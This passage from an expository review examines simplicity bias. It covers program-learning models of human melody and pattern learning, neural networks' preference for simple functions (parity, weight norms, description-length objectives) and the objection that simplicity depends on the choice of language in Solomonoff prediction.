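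The library also affects the search. In ten draws from the prior, the chance of proposing *up*(D,3) at least once rises from 5% to 99%, while the chance of proposing *up*(D,2) falls from 5% to about 1%. The 2026 model then chooses among its candidates at random, favouring those with a lower total cost. Short programs therefore have an advantage both when the learner draws candidates and when it compares them.

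### Simulated learners and the order of melodies

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues trained simulated learners on 1,000 real melodies and tested them on 500 others, averaging about 50 notes. They compared a fixed grammar, which treats every melody as a new problem, with an adaptor grammar.

Both the fixed grammar and the adaptor grammar made fewer errors when they could use longer programs or search more. Training improved the adaptor grammar but made no difference to the fixed one. With the same resources, the adaptor grammar made fewer errors than the fixed grammar, and its performance depended less on the search budget. On new melodies, each described by a single sampled program, the two did about equally well after little training, but only the adaptor grammar improved with more.

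It also shared more subprograms between melodies (50–80%, compared with 20–50% for the fixed grammar). A larger search budget reduced sharing because the learner more often found a program that suited one particular melody.

To measure the effect of order, they presented the same 50 melodies in 1,000 random orders. Libraries from different orders shared on average only 3.19% of their subprograms. Part of this difference comes from the randomness of the search, so they also ran each order twice and compared how well the two libraries generalised to new melodies. The errors in the two runs had a correlation of 0.286, so order accounted for about 29% of the variation between runs and chance for the rest. Runs with different orders had a correlation of −0.052. The paper reports this as highly significant, but a correlation that small is not highly significant with 1,000 pairs.

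Learned libraries generalised better on average than libraries of randomly generated subprograms, but their results varied about as much. With an unlucky order, a learner might therefore do no better than with a random library.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to design a good order for the melodies. At each step they chose the melody expected to add most to the library's synergy, the information about melodies that subprograms carry together but not separately. This improved generalisation by about a fifth of a standard deviation over a random order.

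The 2024 learner has two limitations as a model of people. It divides a melody into stretches and settles on a subprogram for each in turn, so it misses patterns that span the whole melody. It also never rewrites old library entries in light of later ones. The study included no human participants, so its order effects are predictions about people.

### Two libraries instead of one

The 2026 model adds a second search limit, the backtracking budget, which determines how many recent subprograms the learner may revise. It also splits the library into a local one, which holds subprograms from the current melody and starts empty for each new one, and a global one, which accumulates subprograms across melodies. A motif that recurs throughout one song can therefore have a short encoding in that song without having one in every other song.

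Zhou and colleagues compared this hierarchical model with four others in 100 simulation runs on 50 melodies. With β = 1, it had the lowest total cost on the training melodies and on new ones. The model with a single library came second in training, but the test in the supplement indicates that on new melodies it did worse than a much simpler model that can only encode repeated notes. Being able to store programs is therefore not enough for good generalisation. More search even made the fixed grammar perform worse, because it found more elaborate programs whose benefits did not make up for their length.

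The hierarchical model's advantage nearly disappears at β = 10. Zhou and colleagues write in the main text that its performance drops to that of the single-library model, but they still find a small difference in the supplement (p = 0.010). With this setting, the learner would accept ten wrong notes to save one bit, so it has little reason to store any structure. They also report that the values fitted to people lie within the simulated range, from 0.1 to 10. The result at β = 10 therefore limits the claim that two libraries are generally better, but it need not affect the model's account of most participants.

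### Ninety-six people and five melodies

In the accompanying online experiment, 96 people each learned five melodies. Every melody used six different notes and was divided into six segments of about 15 notes. For each of the first five segments, participants pressed the keys shown on the screen and then played the segment from memory. They then improvised the sixth segment, which they had never heard. Correct notes earned a bonus throughout.

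Participants got 46% of the notes wrong in recall. Random key presses would be wrong 83% of the time, and a model that predicts each note from the previous one was wrong 64% of the time. People therefore remembered more than which notes tend to follow which, though not necessarily as programs.

Zhou and colleagues compared stretches of each response with the original. They called an error a simplification if some small program described the response with a better combination of accuracy and length than any small program could achieve for the original. Simplifications had a frequency of 0.293, compared with 0.055 for repeating earlier material, 0.047 for playing the right notes too early or late, and 0.007 for playing a stretch too high or low by a constant amount.

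The comparison favours simplification because simplification is defined much more broadly. A shift in pitch or time has to match the original exactly, whereas a simplification only has to score as simpler than the original. If people replaced forgotten stretches with random ones of similar complexity, about half of the replacements would be simpler than the originals. The paper does not report this chance baseline. A better test would compare how often errors made a melody simpler with how often they made it more complicated.

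Participants sped up as they played a segment, but occasional sudden pauses divided it into groups of 4.8 notes on average. They responded more slowly where the hierarchical model begins a new subprogram, as expected if starting a subprogram takes effort. The effect remained when the analysis also included the boundaries predicted by the other models.

Responses were also slower at the repetition model's boundaries. The model's coefficient was about half as large (5.7 compared with 11.7), but the estimate was more certain (z = 11.2 compared with 4.3). Pressing the same key again is easy, so part of the slowing at the end of a run may come from moving to another key. The end of a climb often requires a change of direction too, and the analysis did not control separately for finger movements.

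The models' predictions also overlap. The hierarchical model's boundaries had a correlation of 0.66 with the single-library model's and 0.58 with the fixed grammar's. In the joint analysis, the single-library model had a negative coefficient, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the overlap and don't count as evidence against that model. By the same reasoning, the hierarchical model's large coefficient is weak evidence that people have two libraries instead of one.

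People made more errors on segments with longer descriptions under the hierarchical model, even after the analysis controlled for the number of notes and how predictable each note was from the last. Description lengths under the fixed grammar and the repetition model also predicted errors. The fixed grammar had the largest coefficient (0.34, compared with 0.21 for the hierarchical model), though with a wide margin of error. Because the fixed grammar has no library, these results support description length as a measure of difficulty more than they support including a library in the model.

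### Which model fits each person

Zhou and colleagues then fitted all five models to each participant's choices of notes. The table also shows how often the fitting procedure correctly identified each model from data it had generated, and how well each model predicted differences in error rates when people improvised.

| Model | What it can reuse | People it fitted best | Identified when true | Correlation with errors in improvisation |
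|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs of one note | 3 | 68% | 0.14 |
| Chunking | Stretches stored note by note | 2 | 72% | 0.12 |
| Fixed grammar | Nothing from earlier melodies | 17 | 73% | 0.06 |
| Single library | Subprograms, from one library for all melodies | 21 | 88% | 0.11 |
| Hierarchical | Subprograms, from a local and a global library | 53 | 98% | 0.23 |

The hierarchical model had the best average fit by a large margin, with a BIC of 2,650 compared with 3,361 for the single-library model (lower is better). But it was the best-fitting model for only 53 of the 96 people.

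The single-library label is unreliable. When the procedure chose that model for simulated data, the model had generated the data only 55% of the time, because the procedure often gave the same label to data from simpler models. Some of the 21 people in that row may therefore have had no library of programs.

The corresponding figure for the hierarchical model is 76%, and mislabelling can't easily explain its success. If each model generated the same number of simulated data sets, the procedure mislabelled at most 31% of any one rival's data sets as the hierarchical model's. Even if all 96 people had used that rival, only about 30 would have been assigned to the hierarchical model by mistake. But this calculation assumes that everyone used one of the five models. Someone who relied on rhythm or a familiar tune would still be assigned to whichever of the five came closest.

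The improvised segments provide a test on new data. People's notes differed from the real continuation 78% of the time, close to the 83% expected by chance, so they could not predict the melody well. But the model only had to predict what people would play. On average it gave their notes a probability equivalent to about 62% each, compared with 37% for the model that uses only the previous note and 17% for random choice. (These percentages assume that the published scores are totals for a continuation of about 14 notes, which the score for random choice implies.)

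The correlation of 0.23 between predicted and actual error rates is much less impressive, since it explains about 5% of the variation. The published p-values are also too small for 96 independent observations, so the tests probably count several continuations per person. With one observation per person, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.41, which includes the correlations of all four rivals.

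Another result concerns how people divide reuse between the two libraries. In a simplified form, the model chooses a subprogram π with probability proportional to

n_local + α_local n_global + α_local α_global H(π),

where n_local and n_global count its earlier uses and H(π) is its probability under the basic grammar. Zhou and colleagues found that α_global − α_local was larger for people whose melodies had more structure in common with one another, and interpreted this as greater reliance on the global library. The formula suggests the opposite. Raising α_global favours new subprograms over those in the global library, while raising α_local gives the global library more weight.

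The researchers also chose the language. All the models except repetition and chunking use the same six operations, which climb, descend, move in regular steps, repeat, reverse or copy notes, and so does the definition of a simplifying error. Some participants reported looking for repeated notes and "constant decreases", which fits these operations, but others reported making up a beat or imagining a tune. A language with operations for rhythm or harmony could give different lengths and boundaries. The experiment therefore supports the combination of this language and a preference for short programs, but doesn't test either separately.

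The experiment also did not test the effect of order directly. Participants received randomly chosen melodies, and the study did not compare groups that heard the same melodies in different orders. Zhou and colleagues propose such an experiment as future work.

### Storing what will be useful later

An adaptor grammar adds to its library by counting past uses. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) argue that people instead store parts they expect to need. In two experiments, each with 30 participants, people built patterns on a 10-by-10 grid by applying operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting to simple shapes. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later tasks.

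In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so saving completed patterns was a good strategy. In the second, patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, h. The four patterns were made by adding a shape to h, subtracting a shape from h, overlapping h with a shape, and adding a shape to an inverted h.

A standard measure of a helper's value is its size multiplied by the number of solved tasks in which it appears. After the first pattern in a group, h and the complete pattern have each appeared once. The complete pattern is larger, so compressing past tasks favours saving it, even though only h will help with the next three patterns.

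Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that models based on compressing past tasks couldn't explain how people's helpers reflected the hidden structure, and neither could a language model that wrote its own helper functions. However, they define compression of future tasks only as a general principle and leave open how a learner predicts those tasks. None of their six computational models makes such predictions, so the evidence for the principle comes mainly from the failure of the alternatives. Still, it suggests that counting past uses is too simple a rule for building a library.

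People may also value reuse for its own sake. *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (2023) reports that people who wrote programs considered both the number of actions and the program's length, but reused parts more than MDL predicts. A grammar that makes reused parts more probable gave better predictions. That grammar also defines code lengths, so the result is evidence against only one way of measuring program length.

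### Simple paths through a maze

Even with a library, finding the shortest program can take a lot of searching. Rubino, Dayan and Wu (2026), in *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, tested whether people use something easier to compute. Participants guessed their way along a hidden path through a maze, moving left, right or up. When they made a wrong move, they lost a "life" and stayed where they were.

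In the first two experiments, each path had 32 moves and was built by repeating two four-move blocks, such as left, left, up, up. A template like ABABABAB determined the order of the blocks. A person who recognised block A could predict the rest of its moves, and one who expected a simple template could guess which block came next.

Rubino and colleagues scored templates and paths by "fragment simplicity", which counts the repetitions and mirror symmetries in all stretches of two or more consecutive symbols. ABAB scores 3 because ABA and BAB are each symmetrical and the whole string repeats AB. A template of eight symbols has only 28 stretches to check, so computing the score doesn't require searching for a shortest expression.

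In the first experiment, 66 people had the building blocks explained to them in advance. They were more accurate on paths with simpler templates, and the fragment score for templates predicted their accuracy better than the length of the shortest expression did, by about 100 BIC points. But this advantage depended on letting the effect of simplicity vary with time pressure, the round and the position in the maze. Without those interactions, the shortest-expression length for paths did slightly better (a BIC of 124,168 compared with 124,173).

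In the second experiment, 59 people received no information about the blocks. The fragment score for individual moves was now the best predictor, beating shortest-expression length by 27 points with the interactions and 77 without them. These results favour a rough measure of regularity over exact program length, at least for one language of expressions. They don't show how people arrive at their guesses, because the score evaluates sequences but doesn't generate them.

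People also preferred simple templates when choosing between two blocks. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in simplicity multiplied the odds of choosing a block by 1.67, after controlling for a tendency to repeat the previous block. The mazes gave no explicit reward for reuse, unlike the program-writing task, which Rubino and colleagues say rewarded using fewer primitives.

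A third experiment, with 60 people, removed the building blocks but kept the frequencies of moves and of pairs of successive moves. Participants still favoured moves that made the path simpler, although a stronger preference did not make them more accurate. The preference weakened as they went through each maze but not from one maze to the next. This preference therefore can't be just a strategy that people learned from the regular paths in the first two experiments.

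In the second experiment, participants saw the same mazes in different random orders. Those who happened to get simpler templates in the first half relied more on building blocks in the second half. The effect was small (p = 0.030), but it fits the idea that early experience influences what people store.

The results under time pressure fit the library models less well. In half of the rounds of the first experiment, participants had only 20 seconds per maze, and their accuracy fell from 74% to 69%. Their preference for simple templates did not change measurably, but they used the building blocks less. Zhou and colleagues, who cite this study, expect people with less time for search to rely more, not less, on what they have already stored.

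Rubino and colleagues suggest that newly learned blocks save effort only after enough practice. In the first experiment, people who relied more on blocks also responded more slowly. But in the melody model, a subprogram becomes easier to store and find as soon as the learner has used it. If retrieving a subprogram also took effort that decreased with practice, the model could account for both the slower responses and the reduced use of blocks under time pressure.

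## Simplicity bias in neural networks

The simulated melody learners favour short programs because researchers put program length into their objective. The objective for an artificial neural network usually includes no measure of length. A network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step to reduce errors on a set of examples. A network with more weights than examples can fit random labels, so it could fit real ones with a rule that fails on every new case. Yet trained networks often predict new cases well, so something besides the training errors must favour some rules over others.

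Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis proposed in 2018 that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, so training tends to find a simple function. In 2020, Shah and colleagues pointed out that this bias can be harmful because networks may rely entirely on the simplest useful feature, even if a more complex one predicts better.

### Networks with random weights

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured simplicity bias on Boolean functions of seven variables. Such a function outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible combinations of values, so a string of 128 bits describes it completely. There are 2^128 of these functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

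In one experiment, researchers set the weights of a network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that produce a function f is an estimate of P(f), its prior probability before any training. Some functions came up repeatedly, and most of these were simple. If all functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

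To measure simplicity, Mingard and colleagues used a complexity score based on Lempel–Ziv compression of a function's 128-bit string. Writing K̃(f) for this score, they describe the prior as

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. This is an upper limit, so complex functions must be improbable, but a simple function may be improbable too.

Neural networks are biased towards simple functions, but they may predict well because of some other property. Earlier studies couldn't easily test this because they could hardly change the strength of the bias. Mingard and colleagues found that they could weaken it in networks whose units use the S-shaped function tanh by making the random weights larger. They raised the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

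They then trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1. When it was very complex, both did badly. The networks with σ_w = 1, which had the stronger simplicity bias, usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned more complex ones.

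Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. This bias is too weak to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). At α = 1, all levels of complexity are about equally likely, and the networks with σ_w = 1 were close to this point. At α = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 are together 65,536 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

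Mingard and colleagues tested whether the prior, which comes from drawing a network's weights at random, also predicts the results of ordinary training. By Bayes' rule, a function's probability after training should be proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it fits the training set. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9^64, or about one in 850. Predictions made this way matched the main features of 1,000 training runs, for several targets and sizes of training set. The simplicity bias therefore seems to come mostly from the network's design rather than the training procedure, at least for small Boolean functions.

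The same pattern appeared with photographs and handwritten digits. Larger initial weights led to more errors, and the gap between strongly and weakly biased networks narrowed when the researchers corrupted labels to make the target more complex. But for images they had to use another proxy, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. It measures how easily a small change to an image changes its label, and has no direct connection with program length.

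The Boolean experiment has a related weakness. Raising σ_w pushes a tanh network into a "chaotic" regime, in which its layers amplify small differences between inputs. The functions it produces then have less compressible strings but are also more sensitive to single inputs, and either change could explain the errors. The essay *Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a broader doubt about the proxy by pointing out that every predictor favours short descriptions in some code, so whether this bias counts as Occam's razor depends on the choice of language.

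### How the preferred rule changes with more data

If networks do favour short descriptions, the rule they settle on should depend on how much data they have. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive this from a two-part code. A model p that predicts labels y from inputs x has an expected total cost, apart from a term that is the same for every model, of

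L(p) + N × (excess bits per label),

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model and N is the number of training examples. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the labels and the model's. The cost of the model is paid once, while the excess is paid again for every label.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per label, while a rule takes 400 bits to describe and no extra bits per label. For N labeled examples, the shortcut takes 100 + 0.3N bits in total and the rule takes 400. The shortcut therefore gives the shorter description until N reaches 1,000, where the two are equal, and the rule gives the shorter one beyond that.

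Suppose a more elaborate model takes 2,400 bits to describe. By using quirks of the place where the data were collected, it needs 0.1 fewer bits per label than the rule and 0.4 fewer than the shortcut.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Rule | Elaborate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 450 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,400 |
| 5,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 2,400 |
| 20,000 | 8,100 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
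| 50,000 | 20,100 | 5,400 | 2,400 |

The rule has the lowest total between 1,000 and 20,000 examples. If the quirks are absent elsewhere, a learner that minimises the total will do worse there once it has more than 20,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was at least 5, and each image contained up to three kinds of clue.

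- The shape of the digit determined the label, except for a share of labels that the researchers flipped at random.
- The digit was red or green. In one "environment", red went with the high digits, and in the other with the low ones.
- A column of pixels at the edge held a watermark, drawn from a different set of random patterns in each environment.

In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one environment and there were no watermarks. Colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, which wasted 0.81 bits per label, while shape predicted it perfectly but was harder to learn. In the second, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and 15% of the labels were flipped. A learner that had memorised all 100 watermarks, 50 for each environment, could identify an image's environment and then read the label off the colour without error, while one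 that relied on shape would waste 0.61 bits per label.

To estimate L(p) for one clue, the researchers shuffled all the others so that a network could learn only that one. They trained new networks on larger and larger sets and used each network to encode the next block of labels, a method called prequential coding. Early networks predict badly and use more bits than the final one. The sum of these extra bits is the estimate of L(p). If the networks use half an extra bit on each of the first 600 labels and none after that, the estimate is 300 bits. The researchers also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough idea of a digit's shape takes fewer bits to describe than a precise one.

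Marty and colleagues then trained the networks on the full images. To find which clue the networks relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. In the first scenario, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with still more, which made them less reliable on images without the familiar watermarks.

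Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The published points also lie close to the line where the two are equal, so the predictions were not all too large by the same factor, an error that a correlation would not detect. Noisier colours made the switch to shape come earlier, and larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape, as the cost equation implies. The observed changes were gradual, whereas in the theory the learner drops one clue entirely when it takes up another.

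This is good evidence that separate learning curves can predict which of several clues a network will use when it sees them together. It is weaker evidence about description length more generally, because the estimate of L(p) comes from the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts, and a clue counts as simple if such a network learns it from few examples. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, since each point on a learning curve requires training a new network from scratch.

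### A short rule that is hard to learn

A one-line program can compute the parity of a string of bits, but neural networks do not learn this function easily. Parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so changing any single bit changes the answer.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on a version of the parity task in which only half of the d input bits count, and the network has to learn which half. Specifying the half takes 13.7 bits for d = 16, where there are 12,870 possibilities, and 19.4 bits for d = 22, where there are 705,432. A learner who knew that the answer was a parity could try all 705,432. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so thirty examples would almost always be enough to identify the right one.

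The networks needed far more examples. A fully connected network reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and of up to 22 bits from 80,000. Ten times as much data therefore let it learn parities whose descriptions were about six bits longer. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, got only 60% of new cases right on 22-bit parities after training on 80,000 examples.

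Marty and colleagues' method therefore gives this parity a very long description for that transformer. Predicting 60% of labels correctly saves at most 0.2 bits per label, which is the saving if the network predicts one label in five with certainty and guesses the rest. A prequential code would use at least 0.8 bits for each of the first 80,000 labels, or about 64,000 bits in all. The shortest program that generates those labels from the inputs needs 19.4 bits for the choice of positions, plus a fixed amount for the parity routine. The network's bias may well be a preference for short descriptions in some code, but parities don't have short descriptions in that code.

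Paren notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a "simple" function, but expects the various definitions to agree closely outside carefully constructed cases. Parity is one of those cases, so program length may still be a good guide to a network's simplicity bias on photographs or speech. But the parity example shows that a good match between program length and that bias on ordinary data depends on the data as well as the network.

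The cost equation compares only total description lengths, so it has no term for training time, which decided the result in one comparison from the parity experiments. With a fixed number of training steps, a transformer that saw 8,000 examples at d = 18 got 76% of new cases right, while one that saw 80,000 got 50%, no better than guessing. The second network could not fit even its own training set, because it learned more slowly when the examples were more varied. When Paren gave it ten times as many steps, it got every new case right. Training time limited this network much as the search budget limits the melody learner. Marty and colleagues also found that more data can do harm, but their watermark networks did worse because they fitted their training data better as they got more of it.

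Transformers did better than fully connected networks when some training labels were wrong, but worse on long parities. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and the two types also differed in learning rate and regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting).

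Errors in the inputs have a different effect from errors in the labels. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped input bits at random during training and then tested networks on clean inputs. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Transformers recovered parities and majority votes over a few bits, often where LSTMs, an older type of network, failed. But transformers usually failed to recover randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even when they predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible.

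For example, suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit 30% of the time. When the noisy bits read 111, the original bits were 111 in only 34% of cases. The best prediction from noisy bits is therefore always 0, a function with no sensitivity. Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to a combination of this effect and the transformers' preference for low sensitivity. In the three-bit example, though, noise alone would lead a learner with no simplicity bias to make the same mistake if it minimised its errors on noisy data.

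### Small weights and short programs

Most training procedures include one explicit preference, weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Programmers add it because it improves predictions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in certain networks it comes close to a preference for short programs, even though it is defined only in terms of the weights.

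The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over and add a cell of working memory at each step, so that they can run any program. Their weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a whole multiple of some step δ and lies below a fixed maximum. Write ‖θ‖ₚᵖ for the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay traditionally penalises. For a computable function f that always gives an answer, the networks that compute f satisfy

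min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Every nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ, so each adds at least 1 to the left-hand side. The smallest norm therefore essentially counts the nonzero weights, and the theorem gives the number a function needs. The proof translates in both directions.

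Suppose a network with s nonzero weights computes a function f. After removing the units that have no effect, we can describe the network by listing the position and value of each nonzero weight. Each position takes about log₂ s bits, and each value takes a number of bits that doesn't grow with s. Adding a fixed program that simulates such networks gives a program for f of about s log₂ s bits. The shortest program for f, whose length is K(f), can't be longer than this, so s must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

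To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's n bits in the pattern of zeros and nonzeros in a large square table of weights. A b × b table with k nonzero entries has at least (b²/k)^k possible patterns, so each nonzero entry can carry log₂(b²/k) bits. For a suitable b, this is close to log₂ n when the program is very long, so about n/log₂ n nonzero entries are enough. All of them can have the smallest permitted value, δ. A small circuit reads the table entry by entry, and a fixed set of further weights runs the program. Both are negligible compared with the table when n is large.

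With Musat's choice of table, the number of nonzero weights gets close to its limit, n/log₂ n, only for very long programs. For a program of a million bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but the table needs about 375,000 nonzero weights. At a trillion bits, it still needs about twice n/log₂ n. Another table might do better, but the theorem gives no bound for any particular length.

Musat also shows that, with the right strength of weight decay, the network that minimizes the training objective gives nearly the shortest two-part description of the data, in that the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1. The right strength depends on the length of the shortest description, which nobody knows in advance, but only through its logarithm, which rises from about 20 to 30 as the length grows from a million bits to a billion.

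This result concerns only the global optimum and gives no reason to think that training finds it. It also doesn't seem to extend to the kind of prior that Mingard and colleagues measured. Musat considers increasingly large looped networks with independent random weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network drawn never produces any output. Giving each function a probability that falls exponentially with its smallest norm also fails, because there are about 2^(s log₂ s) functions with a norm of s, in units of δᵖ. This number grows faster than any exponential penalty shrinks, so the probabilities add up to infinity. Musat leaves open whether some other distribution of weights would work, but a match between the full priors looks unlikely.

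The theorem requires constant precision because, with unlimited precision, a single tiny weight could hold an entire book in its digits. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, raise this objection to ordinary weight penalties and propose penalizing the digits rather than the weight's size. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 gets a small penalty, while the smaller number 0.02234 gets a larger one because it has to be written as 1,117/50,000.

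They tested the proposal on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and had to predict the next symbol. The sequences came from artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched parentheses. Each search started from a network that already solved the task perfectly and used a genetic algorithm to look for changes that improved the objective. With a good objective, the search should keep the perfect network or replace it with an equivalent one that has a shorter description.

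For matched parentheses, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. A search with description length in its objective ended with a network that was also 113 bits long, and its loss on test strings was within 0.1% of the best possible. When the objective used a penalty on squared weights instead, the search ended with a 1,140-bit network whose loss was 10.7% above the best possible. On a language of nested sums, optimizing for description length shortened a hand-built network from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy.

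Part of the difference arose because these searches could add units and connections. When Abudy and colleagues allowed changes only to the weights, the squared penalty still lengthened the parentheses network to 408 bits, but the test loss was only 1.2% above the best possible. In both cases, the search moved away from a perfect solution because another network scored better on the objective. This shows that penalising the size of weights is not a general substitute for penalising their description length. It doesn't contradict Musat's theorem, which rules out high-precision weights and assumes a well-chosen penalty strength.

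### Training transformers for short descriptions

Abudy and colleagues had to use a genetic algorithm because standard training needs an objective that changes smoothly, and the description length of a fraction changes in jumps. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a description-length objective that standard methods can minimise. Ideally, this objective would also reward a transformer for capturing any regularity a program can express, not only those that produce simple weights.

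Some description length objectives for transformers are provably asymptotically optimal. The proof uses a transformer with most of its weights set to imitate a universal computer, and stores the program in extra tokens at the start of the input. A prior over weights can then give each of these transformers a code length equal to the length of its program. As the number of layers and the space for the program grow, the shortest total description gets within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve. As in the invariance theorem, the constant does not depend on the data, so the guarantee may mean little for a small data set.

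Imitating a universal computer is a wasteful way to use a transformer, so Shaw and colleagues also give a more flexible version that keeps the guarantee. It describes each weight by a probability distribution instead of an exact value. A weight that has to be exact takes many bits, while one that makes no difference can keep its default distribution and takes none. The defaults are mixtures of bell curves shared by groups of weights, so the description is short when many weights cluster around a few values. The description length varies smoothly, so ordinary training methods can minimize it.

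They tested this objective on parity, this time with the answer depending on every bit in the string. Transformers trained on this task usually fail on strings longer than those seen in training. For comparison, the researchers built a compact solution by hand, using a compiler that turns short programs into weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Correct on training strings | Correct on longer strings |
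|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Training errors only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective ranks the solutions correctly, since the hand-built network has by far the shortest description and is the only one that works on longer strings. But training from random weights ended at a description more than 3,000 times as long. This failure came from the search, unlike the one in Abudy and colleagues' experiments with ordinary penalties, which came from the objective. The first row is also evidence against the idea that ordinary training finds the shortest description by itself, because training missed a compact network that fitted all the training strings.

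To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. Training again failed to find a much shorter solution that they had built by hand. In the hand-built solution, the shared distribution had several narrow peaks, so weights could be encoded with few bits if they took one of a few standard values. During training, the distribution had collapsed into a single broad peak. They suggest looking for training methods that prevent this collapse, or for other objectives with the same guarantee. A person can write down the compact solution for parity or copying but not for a task such as translation, so researchers could not tell from a poor result on translation whether the objective or the search was at fault.

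## Whether simplicity depends on the language

Given a universal machine U and a particular record s of 1,000 fair coin flips, we can build another machine, U′, that reads the first bit of its input. If that bit is 0, U′ prints s and halts. If it is 1, U′ runs U on the rest of the input. U′ is universal too, because it can run anything that U can.

On U, the shortest program for s takes about 1,000 bits, while the shortest for 1,000 alternating bits might take 50. On U′, s takes 1 bit and the alternating string takes 51, since every string other than s needs one more bit than on U. The invariance theorem still holds, because lengths on U′ exceed those on U by at most one bit, and lengths on U exceed those on U′ by at most about 1,000. But s, which has no pattern, is now the simplest string of its length. A prior that gives each string a weight of 2^(−K) favours the alternating string over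 s by 2^950 to 1 on U, but favours s by 2^50 to 1 on U′.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) makes the same point with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue" emeralds. An emerald is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is the shorter hypothesis. In a language where "grue" is a basic word and "green" needs a definition, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter, and it predicts that the next emerald will be blue. Similarly, a "natural" machine has a shorter program for endless zeros than for ten zeros followed by ones, while a "gruesome" machine has the reverse. After ten zeros, the natural machine therefore favours another zero and the gruesome machine favours a one.

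### Every predictor has a code

The objection also applies to learners not designed around programs, because any predictor that gives each next bit a probability defines a prequential code. Suppose a gambler always expects a run to end, and gives a probability of 0.9 to the next bit being different from the last. In the gambler's code, 1,000 alternating bits take 153 bits and 1,000 zeros take 3,320. The gambler prefers short descriptions as consistently as any other learner, but constant sequences are very complex in the gambler's language.

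Saying that a learner has a simplicity bias therefore rules out very little unless one names the language. *Solomonoff induction* adds that the same is true of the claim that a learning method approximates Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weights all programs by their length. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation under which it counts as an approximation.

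Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) raises the objection against a theorem that computer scientists had used to justify preferring simple hypotheses. According to the summary in Keinath-Esmail and Louis's reply, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), a different encoding can change which hypotheses count as simple, and therefore which ones the learner considers.

This objection does not apply to claims whose language is specified in advance, because those claims can turn out false. It is still disputed whether anything justifies choosing one language over another.

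### Agreement in the long run

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. His prior for a sequence is the probability that U prints something beginning with that sequence when its input is a stream of coin flips, so a program of l bits contributes 2^(−l). For any two universal machines, the priors they define are each at least a fixed fraction of the other. Neth explains that, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, their predictions then almost surely converge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero.

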